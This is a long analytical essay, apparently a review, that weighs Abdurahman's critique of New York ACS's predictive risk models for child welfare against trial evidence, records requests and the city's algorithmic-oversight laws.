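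The service utilization model might even reduce surveillance. If managers see that low-risk families are staying in services for too long, they could end those services sooner. This suggests that the agency has some reason to do more than enrol families. But the disclosure states only that managers use the reports to understand how programmes use their capacity, so it is unclear whether any family has left sooner.

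### The case for prediction

Supporters of these models compare them with people deciding without them. "The gut isn't just that good at this," Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny County's human services department, told StateScoop. Staff often have only a few minutes to make sense of long, scattered records. FREOPP adds that reviews of serious incidents usually find earlier reports that each seemed minor on their own. ACS had investigated five reports about Zymere Perkins before he died.

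The best evidence for this view comes from a randomised trial in Colorado with a total sample of 4,681. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let hotline screening teams see a risk score for some reported families and not for others. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the chance that a child would enter foster care. Access to it did not change the overall rate of investigation, but it reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent (revised in February 2026 from 29 per cent). Hospital records are a much better measure than substantiated allegations because they don't depend on a caseworker's judgement. If the result holds up, it seriously challenges the claim that prediction in this field can only do harm.

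Grimon and Mills provide weaker evidence about race. Teams that could see the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, but Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, and the reductions in racial gaps in harm were not statistically significant. The teams also investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so the gains didn't come from following the scores. Their notes suggest that the score let them spend less effort on a family's history and more on the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the tool did better than a rule based on the score alone would have. ACS works somewhat more like that rule, since it reviews the cases at the top of its list.

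A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, is closer to New York's practice because it concerned cases that might need closer scrutiny during an investigation. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors a score alongside the usual records in a trial covering 4,752 child referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. That fall may mean that children were safer, though it could partly reflect that children in foster care were no longer at home for someone to report. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Baron told StateScoop that the tool only nudges staff to pay attention to a family and doesn't tell them to remove a child. ACS similarly says its models exist to direct reviews and services. The Northampton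 result suggests that more attention to high-scoring families can lead to more separations even if no one intends the tool for that purpose.

Over half of referrals in Allegheny County, which has the best-known tool, involve a Black child. Since August 2016, the county's screeners have seen a score for each report of neglect, and the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals from before and after the score was introduced. Before it, screeners sent reports about Black children to investigation 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and it cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The reduction in the removal gap held up when they used a comparison group of abuse reports, which state law requires the county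 to investigate whatever the score.

But the racial gap can shrink even as more families are investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the tool bringing more high-risk white families into investigations. Among the highest-risk referrals of both races, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common. Equal treatment of this kind would not answer Abdurahman, who objects to the surveillance itself. The study also does not measure injury. It counts a case as missed if the county later removed the child, so it relies on the county's own judgement of which children needed to be removed. It was not randomised, and two of its three authors built the tool. Critics also object to the secrecy of the scores, which the Associated Press found that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know.

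Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (2024) covers 121 counties in eight states and finds that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment findings by about 1 per cent. The reductions were concentrated among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. Findings increased among poor and high-risk children, and the tools didn't reduce later confirmed maltreatment. The reductions among Black children count against Abdurahman's prediction, while the increase among poor children fits the article's other theme, the "digital poorhouse", Virginia Eubanks's name for the data systems governments use to monitor and manage poor people. The working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) uses national data from 2010 to 2023 and finds that counties did not investigate more families after adopting screening algorithms.

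One reason for such uneven results may be that staff often take little notice of the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, 2026) analysed transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to a score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying the tool gave too much weight to old history. Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both towards more intervention. The meetings come from a trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The caseworkers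 knew that researchers were recording them.

Caseworkers in Douglas County could look at a score of 19 and decide that it was wrong, but New York's caseworkers can't discount a score that ACS doesn't show them. A high enough score leads to a review whatever the investigator thinks of the family. ACS has not studied how those reviews affect a case, but it could learn a good deal without a randomised trial by comparing families just above the cut-off for review with families just below it.

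## Why does the article hold that fairness and transparency are not enough?

Abdurahman would still object to the model even if ACS made that comparison and found that its reviews prevented injuries. The objection is to the FAT framework (fairness, accountability and transparency), which much research uses to judge algorithms. People who use the framework ask whether a tool's outcomes are fair, who is responsible if they aren't, and whether outsiders can see enough to tell. Abdurahman grants that these questions help to assess a model's effects, but one can answer all of them without asking whether an agency should sort families by risk at all.

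ACS's own fairness goals, for example, can conflict. Weiner and Chor list two tests of "model equity". Parity requires the model to have the same impact on every group. Prediction quality requires the same error rates for every group, so that ACS treats equally risky cases alike. A model might catch half of the children who later have a substantiated allegation and wrongly flag 12 per cent of the rest. If 10 per cent of children in one group and 4 per cent in another later have such an allegation, the model flags 15.8 per cent of the first group and 13.5 per cent of the second. The impact differs even though the error rates are equal. Analysts could even out the flags by setting a different threshold for each group, but then the error rates would differ.

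Abdurahman's objection applies whichever goal ACS chooses. Under both goals, a substantiated allegation counts as the truth about a family, even though ACS's own investigators decide which allegations to substantiate. ACS could also meet either goal by scrutinising more white families, as may have happened in Allegheny County, without scrutinising any fewer Black families.

Abdurahman makes a similar point about the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data produces bad results. She accepts that this is true of policing. A racist police department produces what the civil rights attorney Rashida Richardson and colleagues call "dirty data", and a model fitted to that data sends officers back to the neighborhoods they already patrol. But the saying implies that clean data would solve the problem, and Abdurahman thinks it draws attention away from the infrastructure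 agencies are building to classify poor families and predict their futures. Better data could also require closer monitoring, though it doesn't have to. ACS, for example, has removed some racial information and most identifying details from the severe-harm model.

Abdurahman also writes that people harmed by these systems are not looking for "increased accuracy". The article offers no evidence of what they want, and the accounts of two mothers who spoke to The Markup suggest that people want different things. Karlena Hamblin grew up in foster care and lost a son to it in 2017. When she was three months pregnant with her daughter, ACS held a conference about the family's future. Hamblin doesn't dispute her history, but she objects that ACS can "build a case" from it, and a more accurate model might make better use of that history. Jasmine Mitchell would have more to gain from accuracy, because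 both investigations of her were unfounded.

ACS can review only a small share of its investigations, so a less accurate model would send more of those reviews to families where nothing is wrong and fewer to children in danger. Accuracy therefore matters as long as ACS is choosing which cases to review. Abdurahman's answer has to be that ACS should not be choosing them, which is a claim about the agency rather than its models.

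### What is "Get Out mathematics"?

Abdurahman's alternative begins with a question from Katherine McKittrick's essay *Mathematics Black Life* (2014): "What if we trust the lies—she says she was born free"? The record keeper did not believe the woman, and McKittrick asks what would follow if we did and began to count differently from there. The other half of the alternative's name comes from Jordan Peele's 2017 horror film *Get Out*, in which a Black man visits his white girlfriend's family and finds that their welcome is a trap. The film fits an article about help that turns out to be surveillance, though Abdurahman doesn't explain the parallel.

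Abdurahman argues that official statistics include at best a partial count of the harm done to families in the name of care, and omit what Black people do for themselves. A modeller would treat a family that defies its prediction as an error, but Abdurahman thinks the family may have got away. For example, Kassy, the mother in Washington's study, walked out of her parents' group and threatened to find a lawyer. A caseworker might record that as a failure to engage with services, while in Get Out mathematics it would count as an escape.

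Abdurahman suggests mapping the data systems, building grassroots resistance and holding a public tribunal on past removals. In the author's note, Abdurahman also credits mothers who refuse to open the door without a warrant. The article contains no mathematics and proposes no formula, rival score or new data set.

Zymere Perkins's mother declined prevention services in 2015, a year before he was killed. A count of escapes would treat her refusal much like Kassy's, which is a serious problem. Abdurahman could correctly reply that the agency's records didn't save Zymere either, but that doesn't explain how anyone would tell the two refusals apart.

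### Two requests for records

Abdurahman has doubts about transparency, but the article depends on disclosure. "You cannot abolish or dismantle a system you cannot identify," Abdurahman writes, and spends much of the article trying to identify this one from public documents. Abdurahman also keeps accountability as the "through-line" between present struggles and a different world. These positions are consistent if disclosure is a means of opposing the system. Abdurahman rejects the idea that a system becomes acceptable once people can see into it.

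The agency's response to Lipton's request shows how little the public could see. Lipton sent the request on 29 November 2019 (Abdurahman dates it to December). ACS released the three documents on 15 September 2020, more than nine months later, according to MuckRock's *Administration of Children's Services*, a page on the website that handled the request. The safety exemption that Abdurahman quotes covered only the code, and ACS didn't explain how publishing the code could endanger anyone. Perhaps it feared that abusers would learn to avoid a flag, but a parent can hardly change a child's age or the number of past investigations.

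ACS gave a different reason for withholding its validation studies and the description of the model's data fields, saying they were internal agency material. That reason is harder to defend because the agency's own draft guidelines, which Weiner and Chor had presented sixteen months earlier, called for documents on each model's predictors, performance and intended uses that "external stakeholders" could read.

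ACS also told Lipton that it had found no audits and no reports to oversight bodies. But the files it later gave Feathers include a slide deck dated 4 November 2019, before Lipton's request, and labelled with the initials of its state overseer, the Office of Children and Family Services. ACS may not have considered slides a report. It also took the request to be about software mentioned in a 2018 press release, which may have narrowed its search.

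Feathers waited longer, from May 2021 to December 2022, while ACS extended its deadline eleven times. He received twelve documents, and ACS still withheld others. The Markup then obtained the internal technical audit through its own request and published its findings in May 2025. Disclosure did improve, and much of what outsiders know about the severe-harm model comes from that audit. But journalists needed years to get these records, and an investigation lasts about 60 days, so a parent could not have used this route to answer a flag.

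### Who could stop a model?

Shroff wrote that an external ethics advisory board would provide "valuable advice" on the costs and benefits of the agency's choices. Abdurahman replies that technologists and ACS leaders seem to have settled the model's purpose, method and predictors without consulting the board. If the board had objected, ACS would not have been obliged to listen, and the board would not have been obliged to tell the public.

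The 2019 slides, however, describe two bodies. The Predictive Analytic Advisory Committee "approves or rejects all advanced analytic models". The Predictive Analytic Advisory Group reviews selected proposals for compliance with ethical guidelines and makes recommendations. Shroff's board sounds like the advisory group, which had no veto, so Abdurahman seems right that it lacked power. But the article doesn't mention the committee, which could, at least on paper, stop a model.

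How much that veto constrained ACS depends on who sat on the committee. If the members were ACS managers, the agency was approving its own models. Weiner and Chor name no members. The external stakeholders they list are the three universities that had helped with the models, the contracted service providers and Casey Family Programs. Parents and family defence lawyers are not on the list, although the slides refer elsewhere to meetings with advocacy groups and the draft guidelines call for "diverse representation in oversight groups".

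The dates support Abdurahman's argument. ACS set up the ethics bodies only after it had its first models. The documents released to Feathers include agendas for advisory group meetings in March and September 2018, and a paper on using a model to select cases for quality assurance. The paper is marked "draft for comments" and dated 26 September 2018, two days before the second meeting. By then ACS had been selecting cases with the severe-harm model for four months. The paper may have been a revision, but ACS was evidently still asking for comments after it had started using the model.

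Feathers also requested any reviews of the models by a governance board, committee or outside expert. ACS sent agreements with its university partners and two other papers. Judging by the titles, the two papers discuss ethics and racial equity in general, and none of the documents appears to be a committee's assessment of an ACS model.

### Disclosure without notice

New York now discloses more than it did when the article appeared. Under Local Law 35, passed in 2022, city agencies must report each year on algorithmic tools that affect the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of few cities to publish such a list. A tool qualifies if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps make decisions, and materially affects people's rights, safety or access to services. The number of tools rose from 31 in 2022 to 86 in 2025.

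These reports partly address Abdurahman's complaint that no legal mechanism exists to notify the public if ACS breaks its promise not to score the city's children in general. When ACS extended the severe-harm model to its CARES cases, the city disclosed the change in its annual report. But the report came out after the change and gave families no way to challenge it. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation also published no error rates, results by race or list of variables for the model, so readers cannot tell whether it is any good.

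The Markup found that ACS does not tell parents, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in Family Court, said that nothing in the evidence her office receives from ACS even implies the use of these tools. Knowing about a flag might prejudice caseworkers, and they could easily find out if parents were told. But ACS could notify families once the investigation had closed. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would go further by requiring agencies to tell people when they use an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision.

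The city's general oversight has developed slowly. In August 2026, Comptroller Tom DiNapoli followed up on the 2023 audit of the city's AI governance, which included ACS in its sample of agencies. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only "partially implemented" each of his three recommendations and still had no procedures to monitor accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that some risk assessments were voluntary, that agencies decided for themselves what to report, and that the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

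A new office is supposed to fix much of this. In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that City & State counted as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The package creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints. It also sets citywide standards for "fairness testing, privacy, transparency, and independent evaluation" (New York City Council, 2025), which comes close to writing the FAT framework into law. The office was due by June 2026. After that date City Hall said it was moving ahead and the budget included six positions, but Route Fifty reported no further announcements.

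Six people would oversee 86 tools. The bill creating the office, as summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), provides for risk assessments before agencies deploy a tool. These would come too late for a tool that ACS has used since 2018, though later audits could still cover it. The bill also provides for complaints from the public, but that will be of little use to a parent who doesn't know that ACS has flagged the case.

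Abdurahman predicted that reform on these terms would only produce "an apparatus to regulate and manage" the growth of the digital poorhouse. The record so far fits this fairly well. ACS first used most of the tools on the city's latest list after the article came out, including the provider score card, the housing model and the family conference model, which all score families. New York's rules requiring agencies to publish lists of their tools did nothing to slow the tools' spread. But the city has never given families notice or a right to contest a score, so a reformer can argue that the weakness of the reporting rules doesn't show that these protections would fail.

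### Reform or refusal

Most of the critics Abdurahman draws on share these worries about the models but differ on what to do about them. Richardson edited a 2019 "shadow report" on the city's task force on automated decisions. The report recommended specific forms of accountability for city agencies, including ACS. Its title, *Confronting Black Boxes*, refers to both secretive government and opaque software. Abdurahman calls the report "seminal" but argues that the focus on opacity has made the new forms of state surveillance harder to see.

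The title of legal scholar Stephanie Glaberson's *Coding Over the Cracks* (2019) evokes software covering flaws in the child welfare system, which suggests repairing the system first. Abdurahman answers that prediction not only covers existing flaws but also creates new ways to monitor families. Glaberson's later article, *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing*, is closer to Abdurahman's concerns. Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, for instance when officials give a parent's account of her own family less weight than a score.

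Virginia Eubanks wants to dismantle the digital poorhouse but also presses for protections in the meantime. At a New York panel in early 2018, covered by The Imprint, she asked whether a family that lost a child because of a score would have any recourse. She thought New York's programme was better than Allegheny County's, which gave its tool to hotline screeners. Dorothy Roberts goes as far as Abdurahman in her 2020 essay *Abolishing Policing Also Means Abolishing Family Regulation*.

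Andrew White, then a deputy commissioner at ACS, told the same panel that the agency would use prediction "as carefully, ethically, and thoughtfully as we can" and would keep the tool from frontline caseworkers. Joyce McMillan said she did not believe ethics could be created with predictive analytics. Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, called it the "nuclear weapon of child welfare" and asked what a later commissioner or mayor might do with it after a child's death. His worry applies even if White was acting in good faith, because a new commissioner can easily drop the ethics guidelines a previous one adopted.

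In reply to pragmatists who may find the article's argument "frivolous," Abdurahman says that accepting the terms on which agencies build these tools limits any remedy to "tinkering" with their parts. A bias audit, for example, may end with a certificate that the agency can use to defend its model. A pragmatist would say that abolition is a long way off, that ACS is scoring families now, and that anyone who refuses to work on the rules leaves those families without notice or appeal.

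This reply works better against some reforms than others. A right to notice and appeal would help a parent challenge ACS without requiring anyone to endorse the model. Abdurahman doesn't oppose such protections. In objecting to outsourcing, she defends the procedures that bind government agencies because, despite their limits, they offer at least some "access to accountability". An abolitionist could therefore support the notice provisions of the Digital Fairness Act while opposing a programme to make the scores fairer. Abdurahman doesn't draw this distinction, and the article would be more useful to families under investigation if it did.

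Later writers have mostly used the article for its critique and its language. Washington, in Just Tech, borrows the title phrase to describe how ACS turns intimate data into scores. Another essay published by the Social Science Research Council quotes the article's passage on transparency to argue that calls to make algorithms transparent overlook deeper contradictions in the administrative data. Wexler's organisation quotes the follow-up essay in *Logic*, which describes the supposedly unbiased Allegheny score as a technical translation of "long-standing convictions about Black pathology" (NCCPR, 2022).

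Washington also cites the article for the claim that ACS developed its models after two children died, although the modelling had begun before Zymere Perkins was killed.
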